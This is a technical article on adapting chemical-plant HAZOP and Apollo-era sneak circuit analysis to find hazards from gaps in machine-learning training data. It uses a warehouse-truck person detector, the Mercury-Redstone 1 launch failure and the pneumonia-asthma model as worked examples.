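# Adapting HAZOP and Sneak-Circuit Analysis to Find Hazards Caused by Inadequate Machine-Learning Training

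## How a hazard study works, and what changes when behaviour is learned from data

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method of finding dangers in a design before it is used. A small team examines each part of the design and asks how its behaviour could differ from what the designers intended. Chemical engineers devised the method in the 1960s for pipes, pumps and reactors, and engineers in other fields have since adopted it. Some now apply it to systems that contain machine learning, in which a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

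When a system learns its behaviour from data, the fault may be in its training. The developers may have collected too few examples of some situation, or labelled them wrongly, and the problem stays hidden until the system encounters that situation in use. Engineers who adapt HAZOP to machine learning hope to find such problems early. Sneak analysis, an electrical engineering method for finding unwanted behaviour that can occur even when no part has failed, can also be used for this.

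### Hazards, causes, consequences and safeguards

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in a narrow sense. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a tank of flammable liquid overflowing or a vehicle driving towards a person it will not brake for. A cause is whatever brings the system into that state, such as a stuck valve, a mistaken command or a false reading. The consequences are what follows, from a spoiled batch to a death. A safeguard makes the hazard less likely or limits its consequences, and can be a wall around a tank, an alarm, a rule about who may open a valve, or physical distance.

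*Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) instead defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", which would make the flammable liquid itself the hazard. The system-wide sense suits machine learning better because it separates a model's mistake from the danger. If a model mistakes a shadow for a person, its output is wrong, but whether a hazard follows depends on what the rest of the machine does next.

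### A small HAZOP on a feed line

*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, reproduces a short example from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. Pumps carry a liquid hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank, which feeds a reactor. One pump runs and another is a spare. A controller opens and closes a valve to keep the liquid in the tank at the right level.

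The team first chooses a node, a section of the design small enough to review in one go and with a purpose someone can state. Here the node is the line from storage to the settling tank. The process designer then explains the design intent, the range of behaviour the node should keep to. In this case, hydrocarbon should flow from storage to the tank at the rate that keeps the level steady, within normal limits of pressure and temperature.

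The team then combines prompts called guide words with properties of the node, such as flow or temperature, to suggest deviations from the intent. The process industry has largely settled on seven guide words.

| Guide word | General meaning | Possible reading on the feed line |
|---|---|---|
| No | No part of the intent happens | No hydrocarbon reaches the tank |
| More | Some quantity is too high | Flow, pressure or temperature is too high |
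| Less | Some quantity is too low | A leak or partial blockage cuts the flow |
| As well as | The intent happens, with something extra | Water or air travels with the hydrocarbon |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | One component of a mixture is missing |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intent happens | Liquid runs back towards storage |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The wrong liquid arrives, or the right one goes elsewhere |

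Mocellin and colleagues add "early", "late", "before" and "after" for steps that have a time or an order.

The team looks for the causes and consequences of "no flow", then does the same for "more flow". The two rows below follow Kletz's worksheet. His worksheet goes straight from consequences to actions, so the fourth column is an addition, based on equipment that appears in his drawing and his list of actions.

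| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Storage runs out; the pump stops through a motor fault, loss of power or a corroded impeller | The reactor loses its feed; polymer forms in the heat exchanger | Spare pump | Ensure good communication with the storage area; fit a low-level alarm on the settling tank |
| More flow | The level control valve sticks open; someone bypasses it by mistake | The settling tank overfills | Overflow on the tank | Fit a high-level alarm; check the size of the overflow; lock the bypass when it is not in use |

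The team lists causes separately because the spare pump protects against a motor fault but not against an empty store. The overflow must be large enough to protect the tank, so Kletz's sheet includes a check of the overflow's size.

For "reverse flow", the team looks for anything that could push liquid backwards. A guide-word sheet from the Australian power company Hydro Tasmania (2026) lists as possible causes a rupture upstream, back pressure, or a reaction downstream that raises the pressure there. The meaning of "other than" is less clear. Hydro Tasmania takes it to mean misdirected flow, while Mocellin and colleagues take it to mean the transfer of a wrong material. Pumfrey applies it to any state besides normal operation, such as start-up or maintenance, and calls it a catch-all that needs careful interpretation.

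The Australian state of New South Wales makes HAZOP part of its approval process for hazardous plants. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a team of about five to eight people under an experienced chairperson who is independent of the operator. For each deviation, the team asks whether it is possible, whether it is dangerous or disruptive, whether the operator will know about it, and what change would prevent it or reduce its effects. The team focuses on finding problems and leaves hard solutions for later. The guidelines also advise the team to record existing safeguards that are sufficient, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose.

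### From a phenol plant to software

Flavell-While's 2012 magazine profile, *Trevor Kletz*, traces HAZOP to "critical examination", a technique that ICI used in the 1960s to question management decisions. Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. The study took three days a week for four months and found many hazards and operating problems that the company would not otherwise have foreseen. Kletz, who is commonly believed to have invented HAZOP, was running other plants at the time and became the method's advocate later. Mocellin and colleagues date its rise to standard practice from the 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people.

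The international standard for the method is IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body for electrical and electronic technology. Its second edition, the IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced one from 2001. As the IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) summarises it, a study has four stages:

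1. Definition: the organisers set the scope, objectives and roles.
2. Preparation: they plan the study, collect the design documents, and establish guide words and deviations.
3. Examination: the team works through the design.
4. Documentation and follow-up: someone signs off the record and someone is responsible for each action.

The standard specifies a procedure and a vocabulary more than a list of questions, and it offers its guide words as examples. Its worked cases extend beyond chemistry to an automatic train protection system, an emergency plan and a procedure for sounding horns in a train yard. The standard presents HAZOP as a supplement to sound design and codes of practice, not a replacement for them.

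HAZOP was fairly natural to adapt to software because it analyses flows, and software has flows of data. Many safety analyses begin with a component and the ways it can fail, but HAZOP, as Pumfrey points out, usually begins with the flows between components. Pumfrey's thesis presents a variant for programs, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), and reports case studies and industrial trials of it. Chemical plants adopted computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP, for their control systems. According to guidelines from the NSW Department of Planning, a CHAZOP can reveal, for example, that a single failed input/output card may cut off several control and information channels at once, so the team may call for two independent systems. The same guidelines list badly specified safety functions as another source of danger in computer systems, one that exists even if nothing breaks.

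### How developers make a trained component

A trained component is a system part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Suppose a company wants a camera on a driverless warehouse truck to report whether a person is standing in the aisle ahead.

The developers first collect images from warehouses. Annotators then label them, which for object detection means drawing a box around each person and naming what is in it. If a box is missing or badly placed, the model learns something wrong. The developers use most of the labelled images for training and some to compare versions of the model, and they hold back the rest for a final test.

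Training itself is a search for numbers. The model is a long formula f with adjustable values w, often millions of them. For each image x the formula gives an answer f(x, w), and a "loss" measures how far that answer lies from the label y. The computer adjusts w, a little at a time, to shrink the average over all n training images:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁, w), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ, w), yₙ)]

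Finally the developers run the finished model on the held-back images and count its errors.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on rare cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test images show dark aisles. If the model gets half of the dark ones wrong and 1 per cent of the others, it makes 100 + 98 = 198 errors, and its overall error rate is just under 2 per cent. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a general tendency of learning methods to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. Counting the errors on dark aisles separately would reveal the problem. Engineers call such a subset, whose members share a stated property, a data slice.

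Worse, the original collection may contain no dark aisles. Splitting it then produces a training set and a test set with the same gap, so even a perfect test score doesn't measure how the model performs in the dark. Partly for this reason, the National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the data for checking the model.

### Where HAZOP strains

A HAZOP team can examine the truck's detector from the outside much as it would any other part. The detector sends a message to the brakes, so the team can consider a missing, late or wrong message and trace the consequences of each, but finding the causes is harder.

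An engineer can say what every valve on the feed line is for, but the individual numbers inside a neural network have no assigned purpose, so the team has no intent at that level to apply guide words to. Even the intent of the whole component tends to be imprecise. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the example of the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers cannot check it until they decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden from view, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. For all but trivial tasks, they cannot list the correct output for every possible input.

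A deviation can also occur when no part is broken. A detector that misses a person in a dark aisle is running exactly as its developers built it, so, unlike with a stuck valve, a fitter has no faulty part to replace. Its message, "aisle clear", looks the same whether it is true or false, so it is hard to answer yes to the guideline's question of whether the operator will know about a deviation. Burton notes that conventional safety standards for electronic systems concentrate on malfunctions. ISO 21448, a newer standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise because a function was never good enough for some situation.

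Ordinary programs do not wear out either, and CHAZOP already looks for bad specifications, but faults in a trained model are harder to trace and repair. An engineer can often find and correct the faulty line or missing requirement in a conventional program. A trained model has no specific line of code for dark aisles, and retraining it to improve one situation can change its answers in others.

According to the National Academies, a learning component's training examples take the place of a written specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety therefore depends on the model responding sensibly to inputs the examples don't cover. Their report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The developers wanted it to recognise the animal, but the snow rule also fitted their pictures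 well, and apparently too few of them contradicted it. A team would have had little chance of predicting this from the finished model's wiring alone, but might have done so by asking what the pictures of bears contained "as well as" bears. Several of the adaptations in later sections apply guide words to the data and the training process in this way.

### Burton's causal chain

To use such questions, a team needs an account of how a gap in the data becomes a danger in the world. Burton supplies one by adapting an older model from dependability engineering, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state and the erroneous state to a failure. In the terms used here, the chain has five links:

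1. A training inadequacy: a shortfall in the data, the labels, the objective or the training process.
2. A weakness in the model, which Burton calls an insufficiency.
3. A triggering condition: a situation in use that exposes the weakness.
4. A wrong output.
5. A hazard, if nothing downstream catches the wrong output and the system acts on it.

Unlike the other links, the third comes from outside and is not produced by the weakness. A weakness can therefore stay dormant for years if the matching situation never occurs.

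The developers of the warehouse truck collect images only during day shifts, so the trained model detects people poorly in dim light. One evening the lamps in an aisle fail, a worker steps into the aisle, and the model classifies it as clear. The hazard is that the truck continues towards the worker without slowing down.

Burton also states in symbols what a safe component would have to achieve. Let A(i) mean that an input i meets the assumptions about where and how the system works, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the output M(i) for that input keeps its safety guarantees. The ideal is that for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds too. Nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so engineers measure a failure rate instead:

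λ = (tested inputs that meet A but break G) ÷ (tested inputs that meet A)

They then require 1 − λ to exceed some agreed level. The formula counts every tested input equally, but the true mix of situations in the operating domain (the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work) is never fully known. If A allows dim aisles and the test set has none, λ can be tiny even though the truck is dangerous in dim aisles every evening.

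A single wrong output does not always break a guarantee. In Burton's example of a pedestrian detector for automated driving, the requirement covers any sequence of N images, where the engineers choose N, so one missed frame among good ones may be harmless. Long runs of misses are more dangerous, and a gap in the training data can cause them because the dim aisle stays dim from one frame to the next.

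Safeguards can act at different links in the causal chain. For missed pedestrians caused by poor generalisation, Burton proposes a better balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors during operation. For false alarms caused by changes in the world since training, his table lists only a detector for unfamiliar inputs during operation, with no design-time remedy. Some kinds of missed detection may have no effective check during operation, in which case preventing them depends almost entirely on training.

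Burton's paper illustrates this framework for reasoning but doesn't test it on a working system. Not every weakness comes from training. Burton also names the machine-learning model's architecture as a cause, and a well-trained model can fail if conditions change after deployment. So when a HAZOP team writes "no images from dim aisles" in the causes column, the entry is a hypothesis. The developers can test it by measuring the model's error rate on images from dim aisles, adding such images to the training data, retraining, and measuring again on new dim-aisle images. If the error rate doesn't fall, the team has to look for another cause, perhaps in the camera.

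## Sneak analysis, from electrical circuits to trained models

A HAZOP team tends to look for failed parts, such as a stuck valve or a dead pump, to list in the causes column. A sneak analyst instead assumes that every part works and searches the design for a connection, sequence of events, display or label that could still make the system do something unwanted or keep it from doing something it should.

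Sneak analysis comes from the American space programme. NASA officials feared that hidden electrical conditions could destroy equipment and endanger astronauts, and in early 1968 a team began to look for them in the Apollo spacecraft. Rankin and White (1970), two engineers at Boeing, recorded the team's first two years in the *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook*. The team started without an accurate definition of what it was looking for. By 1970 it had found more than 60 sneak circuits, most of which the crew could avoid by changing a procedure.

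### Four kinds of sneak condition

Rankin and White break every sneak circuit into a stimulus, a path and a response, any of which can cause the problem. They sort sneak conditions into four kinds. The examples below come from their handbook.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sneak path | Current, or some other flow, takes a route that nobody intended | Current runs backwards through a relay coil |
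| Sneak timing | Events happen in an unexpected order, at an unexpected moment or for an unexpected time | Two controls give a motor switch opposing commands, and it cycles without stopping |
| Sneak indication | A display gives a false or ambiguous picture of the system's state | One lamp lights when either of two valves closes, so it cannot show that both have closed |
| Sneak label | The name on a control is wrong or imprecise and may lead an operator to do the wrong thing | A circuit breaker can power a whole system, but its label doesn't show this |

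Other lists of sneak conditions differ a little. The chapter on *Sneak Circuit Analysis* in the UK's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* (R&M stands for reliability and maintainability) has a separate set for software: sneak outputs, inhibits, timing and messages. In both hardware and software, the unwanted condition stays latent until something triggers it, as a model's weakness does in Burton's causal chain.

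### Mercury-Redstone 1

On 21 November 1960 NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule in which it planned to send up its first astronauts. According to NASA's *MR-1*, an extract from the agency's history of Project Mercury, the engine lit on schedule, but the rocket rose four or five inches at most before the engine shut down and it settled back on its fins. The capsule had received the signal for a normal end of powered flight, so it continued its programmed sequence. The escape tower, a small rocket meant to pull the capsule clear in an emergency, rose 4,000 feet by itself. Then the parachutes came out and fell beside the booster.

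After the shutdown, the rocket stood on damaged fins with its destruct system armed, and a high wind could have caught the hanging parachute and blown the rocket over. Nobody could disarm the destruct system until its battery ran down the next morning.

Two days later George Low, a NASA official in Washington, reported what engineers at the launch site believed had happened. A two-pronged plug connected the rocket's tail to the ground and pulled out when the rocket had risen about an inch. One prong came free about half an inch before the other. On this flight, that left the rocket without a connection to electrical ground for 21 milliseconds, just long enough for a relay to close and send the cut-off signal. Engineers at Huntsville, Alabama, still had to confirm the theory when Low wrote.

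The Boeing handbook contains a circuit that NASA supplied as the original example of a sneak. It closely resembles the Mercury-Redstone case, although the handbook doesn't name the flight and the drawing has two separate connectors where Low described two prongs. The current behaves as follows:

1. Before lift-off, current flows through the coil that turns the engine on, reaches a junction, and passes to ground through the tail plug.
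2. The rocket rises and the tail plug pulls out, so the junction loses its route to ground.
3. The second connector is still in place. It joins the far side of the engine-off coil, through the abort switch, to a safety ground.
4. The current takes the only route left, which runs backwards through the engine-off coil to the safety ground.
5. The engine-off coil operates and the engine stops.

The safety ground that the designers had added to stop stray voltages from causing an accidental abort completed the circuit that caused one. Rankin and White attribute this sneak to both an unintended path and bad timing, so a single sneak can be of more than one kind.

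The same arrangement had worked many times before. *Lead-Footed Mercury*, Time magazine's report of the failure, quotes NASA spokesmen as saying that this was the first such delay between disconnections in 60 Redstone firings. Earlier Redstones were lighter and accelerated faster, so less time passed between the two prongs disconnecting. Low wrote that this shorter gap would be "sufficient" for the relay to close, evidently meaning "insufficient". Checks before the flight could not have revealed the problem, because the relay misbehaved only when the rocket was disconnected from ground, and it stayed connected during the checks.

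NASA removed the sneak path by using a longer ground cable, which would stay connected until every plug had come out. Engineers also altered the circuit so that a cut-off signal could not reach the capsule during the first 130 seconds of thrust. If the engine stopped early for some other reason, the capsule would stay in place.

A HAZOP team could in principle have found the same fault by applying "reverse" to the engine-off coil, or "before" to the two prongs. But the team would have needed a drawing of the circuit as it was during those 21 milliseconds, which is the kind of drawing sneak analysts set out to make.

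### Redrawing the circuit and questioning it

A single circuit may run across many sheets of ordinary engineering drawings, and nobody can see all its routes at once. Rankin and White therefore redraw it from the detailed schematics and the wire lists that the factory uses to make the cables. They distrust summary drawings because a small omission in one can invalidate the whole analysis.

The analysts divide the system into four tiers: the main power supply, primary power and control, secondary power and control, and signals. For each tier they draw "network trees", with power at the top and ground at the bottom. They keep the switches, diodes, loads and junctions and leave out almost everything else. At first they draw every switch as if closed in all its positions at once, so that the tree contains every route the current could take. Later they open switches selectively and discard the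 routes that would need an impossible combination of switch positions.

Next they look at how the branches meet at each junction, where only a few patterns occur. In a "power dome", branches from more than one supply come together, and in a "ground dome", more than one branch leads to ground. The "H" combines the two, with a cross-branch linking two junctions that each have paths to both power and ground. Current in the cross-branch can flow in either direction, depending on which switches are closed. Rankin and White say reverse current in an H is generally the most "sneaky" condition. The engine-off coil in the rocket was such a cross-branch.

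The analyst uses the pattern to decide which questions to ask. The handbook lists seven of these "clues", which the Apollo team first gathered from what its early discoveries had in common.

| Clue | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|
| Power to power | Can the switches connect two supplies at different voltages? |
| Ground to ground | Are all the points marked as ground really at the same voltage? |
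| Reverse current | Can the current in a cross-branch change direction? |
| Multiple controls | Can two controls give opposing commands at the same time? |
| Relay race | Does the result depend on which relay moves first? |
| Ambiguous indicator | Does one lamp or meter stand for several conditions? |
| Misleading label | Does the label name everything that the switch directly controls? |

The analyst repeats the questions for each mode of operation, such as normal, backup and emergency. Trees also affect one another without a wire between them, as when a relay coil in one moves contacts in another, so the analyst finally has to examine the trees together. The analyst describes each sneak in a written report with a diagram. Because the trees contain every route, the team also certifies the remaining circuits as free of sneaks.

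All this takes a lot of labour. Boeing wrote a computer program to trace the paths, and the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* describes computer analysis as the only practicable approach for all but very simple systems. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) restricts the method to areas with a high hazard potential because of its high cost.

### The European standard

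Sneak analysis also applies to systems that aren't electrical. *Sneak analysis* (1997), from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), defines a sneak circuit as an unexpected path for a flow of "mass, energy, data or logical sequence" that can start an unwanted function or block a wanted one. This definition covers propellant in a pipe as well as a value passing through a program.

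The analyst begins with the two ends of a possible path. A target is an item that could trigger an undesired event if it came on, or went off, at the wrong time. A source is an item that holds the mass, energy or data. The analyst also prepares an input/output matrix, a table of the state of every input and output in each planned mode. ECSS gives one for a system that controls a heater, from which these rows and columns come:

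| Mode | Start command | 40-volt supply | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Off | Off | Off |
| Heater transition | Off | On | Off |
| Heater | On | On | On |
| Safe | Off | On | Off |

Suppose the target is the heater, the source is the 40-volt supply, and the undesired relation is that the heater comes on when it should be off. The analyst can skip the wait mode because the supply is dead. In the transition and safe modes, the supply is live and the heater should be cold, so the analyst traces every route in the drawings that could connect the supply to the heater. A diode that blocks current in one direction rules out some routes. The analyst then repeats the search for every other source, undesired relation and target.

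The undesired relations come from a table of states. Take a target T that should be on only when two sources, S1 and S2, are both on. Three things that can each be on or off have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combined states. Four agree with the intent, and the other four become questions:

- Can T be on when S1 is on and S2 is off?
- Can T be on when S1 is off and S2 is on?
- Can T be on when both are off?
- Can T be off when both are on?

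ECSS calls these path clues. If the target must be on only at certain times, the analyst also asks whether an intended flow could switch it at the wrong moment. N sources and M targets have 2^(N+M) combined states, so ten sources and five targets have 32,768. For large systems, ECSS advises analysts to concentrate on the most critical targets.

Two further sets of clues come from experience with particular kinds of equipment. "Component+path" clues concern parts that lie on a path. For a switch, one clue is whether a brief connection can form while it changes position. "Component" clues concern a part by itself. For an integrated circuit, one clue is whether the designers considered the highest frequency it will encounter. Analysts use component clues to find sneak labels and "design concerns", which are places where someone misapplied or forgot a design rule.

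When the drawings don't settle a question, the analyst looks for a facilitation condition, a combination of states elsewhere in the system that would open the route, and may then consult experts, do calculations or test a prototype. The designers decide whether a suspected sneak is real.

For software, the analyst works backwards from a command, such as "open valve", to the inputs that could produce it. Along the way, the analyst writes down the condition for taking each branch, such as x > 0, and discards any path whose conditions contradict each other or that no operating mode allows. The method is manageable when a program consists of small modules with few branches. ECSS doesn't recommend it for pure software that already has to undergo inspections and other standard analyses.

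### Carrying the method over to trained components

Several groups have adapted HAZOP to machine learning, but there appears to be no published sneak analysis for trained components with its own steps, clue list and worked example. Some plans for future work also omit the method. In a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) argues that traditional methods fail to capture risks such as dependence on training data, and names four that engineers could adapt, including HAZOP but not sneak analysis.

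The published method closest to sneak analysis of trained models is a form of HAZOP. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends the analysis to the process of making the model, and traces low accuracy to causes such as users' labelling mistakes and missing or incomplete data. It calls such problems "latent hazards" because they cannot lead directly to a mishap. The idea is close to that of a sneak condition.

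The mapping below is therefore built from the classic definitions and has not yet been shown to work in practice. It treats an input's features as sources and the component's output as the target.

| Kind | In a trained component | Clue questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sneak path: unintended correlation | The model relies on a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it | What else do the examples of this class share? Does the answer change if only the background changes? |
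| Sneak timing: stale or mistimed data | The data are out of date, arrive late, or contain information that will not exist yet when the model has to answer | When did someone record each value, compared with the moment of prediction? What has changed since then? |
| Sneak indication: misleading confidence | The model reports high confidence in situations where it is often wrong | Of the answers with 90 per cent confidence, how many are right in each data slice? |
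| Sneak label: wrong annotation | The label on a training example is wrong, so the model learns the wrong answer | Who applied the label, and by what rule? Would a second annotator agree? |

There are documented cases of the first row, such as the system that used snow as evidence of a bear. *Planning for Mistakes*, a text on engineering with machine learning, also describes models that fail to identify cows on a beach. In the warehouse, if everyone in the training images wore a yellow safety vest, the truck's detector might respond largely to the vest and miss a visitor in a dark coat.

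Timing sneaks can start before training. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes "data snooping", in which a model trains on information that it typically won't have in practice. Developers often accidentally fail to keep test data separate while preparing the data, even though they know they should. The model then performs better in testing than it will in use. Data can also become stale. If the warehouse replaces its yellow vests with blue ones a year after training, the old images no longer show what workers look like.

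A misleading confidence score is like the lamp that covers two valves. "Aisle clear, 97 per cent" might mean that the camera has a good view of an empty floor, or that the picture is so dark that nothing in it looks like a person. A program that slows the truck only when confidence is low would not slow it in either case.

The fourth row differs most from the original. A sneak label on a control panel misleads an operator while the system is running, whereas a wrong annotation does its harm during training, and only its effect on the model remains by the time the truck drives. If an annotator skips people half hidden behind shelves, the detector in effect learns to treat such people as background.

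The path clues carry over almost unchanged. Let the target be the command to stop, and let the sources be a person in the aisle and the light from the lamps. The truck should stop for a person whether or not the lamps are on. Of the eight combined states, the four undesired ones are:

- a person present, lamps on, no stop
- a person present, lamps off, no stop
- nobody present, lamps on, stop
- nobody present, lamps off, stop

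Each is a data slice that the developers can collect and test. The second is the dangerous case that a day-shift data set would leave out. The table produces this case without anyone having to think of it, but someone still has to think of light as a source.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case on which to try the mapping. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

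The pattern in the records was real. Doctors considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 asthmatic patients all receive intensive care and 50 of them (5 per cent) die, compared with 11 per cent of other patients, and that 20 per cent of the asthmatic patients would have died at home. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk for asthmatic patients matches the records, but if the hospital sends patients home because of that prediction, the model understates their risk by a factor of four.

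A test on held-out patients would not expose the error, because those patients had received the same intensive care. Similarly, the pre-flight checks on the Redstone missed its sneak circuit because they left in place the connection whose absence caused the problem.

The sneak path question leads most directly to the fault. Asthma is the source, low predicted risk is the target, and the path between them runs through the doctors' decision to give intensive care. The path also resembles the H pattern, since asthma is associated with fewer deaths when doctors respond to it and presumably with more when they don't. An analyst who asked what else the asthmatic patients had in common could have found the answer in their treatment records.

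An analyst could also find this problem by asking about timing. Laying out the events in order would show that treatment comes after the model gives its answer but before the outcome it learned to predict.

A low risk score would be a sneak indication in the classic sense of a false display, because it could lead a doctor to discharge a patient in danger. The narrower question about confidence in each data slice would not help much, because asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, and the model's estimates for them could match the observed death rate perfectly.

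The label question, as worded in the table, does not reveal the fault, because the patients were annotated correctly and those marked as survivors had survived. But the fault does fit the ECSS definition of a sneak label, "incorrect or imprecise labelling of system functions". The output was called "risk of death", but it estimated the risk of death under the care that each kind of patient usually received. The fourth row of the mapping therefore needs another question: what does this output actually estimate, and would its users describe it in the same way?

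This is an easy test because the fault was already known, which makes it easier to find a question that leads to it. The test still shows that the four kinds overlap as much in a trained model as they did in the rocket, so they are more useful as separate prompts for finding faults than as categories for sorting them.

### Where learned paths differ from wires

A patient analyst can trace every wire and switch in a circuit, but tracing the connections in a neural network reveals very little. A small network with three inner layers of 100 units, each connected to every unit in the next layer, has 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 routes between any one input and any one output, and nearly all of them carry some signal. The existence of a path is therefore not a warning sign, as it can be in a circuit. The analyst needs to know which features control the answer, by how much, and for which inputs.

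Some researchers try to isolate the relevant paths. They look for a "circuit", here meaning a small set of a network's components that performs one task, and check whether it behaves like the full model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which such circuits match the full model worst. On a task where a language model completes a sentence with the right name, the published circuit failed to reproduce the full model's behaviour on a significant fraction of inputs. An analyst who used that circuit as a wiring diagram would miss some of the paths.

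The alternative is to infer a path from its effects. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) does this for models that draw on several sources of information. The method is to keep, remove, swap or shorten the sources and see how the answer changes. This helps show whether the model has no working route from the right source, lacks stored information it needs, or has the routes but the wrong one controls the output. The last failure is the closest to a sneak path. Once the tests have identified the missing function, a further step ranks the training examples by their relevance to it.

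The warehouse team could run a simpler version by editing images so that only the colour of the vest changes. If the detector's output also changes, the team has found a sneak path. If it does not, the result covers only the images tested, and the team cannot rule out the path for others. Boeing's analysts could certify a circuit as free of sneaks, but these tests do not justify certifying a trained model in the same way.

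Repairing a trained model is also less certain than repairing a circuit. Engineers eliminated the sneak path in the Redstone with a longer cable. If the developers of the pneumonia model deleted the asthma column, the model might still recover the same information from inhaler prescriptions or a record of wheezing.

Neural networks differ from older technology in degree. Rankin and White left clocked digital logic out of their method. ECSS warns that path analysis is unlikely to find significant problems in a system so complicated that the analyst has to draw its parts as black boxes, and recommends only the component-level questions for such systems. A neural network fits that description well. By the same reasoning, a team should spend less effort tracing paths inside the model and more on questions about things people can inspect, such as the images, labels, dates and the meaning of the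 outputs.

Even then, it is hard to trace a fault in the data to its effect on safety. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports an attempt to identify where faults could enter the development process and work out what each would do to the system. The last step proved "intractable in practice" because the training phase was too opaque and complex. Burton also lists the difficulty of explaining a model's results as a factor that can limit causal analysis. Starting from the target, as ECSS does, avoids part of the problem. A team that starts with the output "aisle clear" when someone is standing in the aisle needs to explain only one kind of output, and can check each suspected source by experiment.

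Classic analysts also had better clues, because their lists came from sneaks that earlier teams had found in real equipment. ECSS requires the final report to include any new clues from the analysis, so the lists can grow. The pneumonia case would add one for medical models: what did doctors do for these patients between the measurement and the outcome?

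## Computer vision: guide words applied to scenes, cameras and test images

Engineers who test camera systems have had a long list of such clues since 2015, when Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna published *CV-HAZOP*. The paper applies HAZOP to computer vision in general, which covers any program that extracts information from images. The team wanted to know which situations a set of test images should contain, and when a developer has tested enough.

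Nobody can answer this by testing every possible image. Even a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^(640×480) possible forms, a number with about 740,000 digits. Testers also can't sort images into groups and test one from each, because nobody can mathematically define a group such as "all images that show a tree". The authors therefore set out to list the conditions that make images hard for a program to interpret, such as glare or fog.

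They call these conditions "visual hazards". In Burton's causal chain, most of them are triggering conditions, not hazards.

The authors considered two other common safety methods, failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, but preferred HAZOP because it works when analysts know little about a system in advance and its guide words prompt ideas.

### Following the light

A HAZOP team needs a design to examine, but a study of vision in general has no particular camera or program, so the authors drew up a generic model that follows information from the scene to the algorithm's answer. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and bounces off one or more objects. It then reaches the observer (the camera), which turns it into digital data for the algorithm. The authors list anything that destroys or distorts information under the part of the model where the loss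 first occurs.

The model has seven "locations", which play the part of nodes in an ordinary HAZOP.

| Location | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|
| Light sources | A lamp flickers 50 times a second |
| Medium | Fog hides whatever is far away |
| Object | A surface has both shiny and dull parts |
| Objects (how several interact) | One object completely hides another |
| Observer: optics and mechanics | Reflections between lenses create a ghost image |
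| Observer: electronics | The exposure is too short |
| Algorithm | The models that the program relies on are incomplete |

The seven locations have 52 parameters in total. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

The authors added ten guide words for space and time to the seven standard ones. "Where else" covers light that arrives from an unexpected direction, and "spatial periodic" covers regular patterns, such as a row of identical posts. "Faster/slower" covers an object that moves at an unexpected speed. With 17 guide words and 52 parameters, the analysts had 884 combinations to consider.

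### From a combination to a checklist entry

For example, the analysts apply the guide word "no" to the texture of the location "object". They first interpret this to mean that the object has no texture, then give the consequence, which is that the object looks uniform. Finally, they record the harm to the program's performance, in this case "No reliable correspondences can be found". A program that matches details between two pictures would have this problem with a blank white wall, which has no details to match.

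At least three of the authors covered each location, working through the combinations separately and then comparing results. Some combinations produced several meanings and others none, since "close" and "remote", for instance, make little sense for a camera's electronics. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in a short article for the magazine *ERCIM News* that nine experts worked on the analysis for one year. It produced 947 meaningful entries, and the authors published the list online. The entries below are simplified.

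| Number | Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Light sources, number | No | There is no light source | The image is nearly black and shows only sensor noise |
| 125 | Light sources, intensity | More | A light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| 706 | Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
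| 1123 | Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Dark areas lose their detail |

Entry 0 is similar to the warehouse aisle whose lamps have failed. A team finds the unlit aisle by applying the guide word "no" to the number of lamps. Light is already part of the model, so nobody has to think of it first, as someone did in the sneak analysis of the truck.

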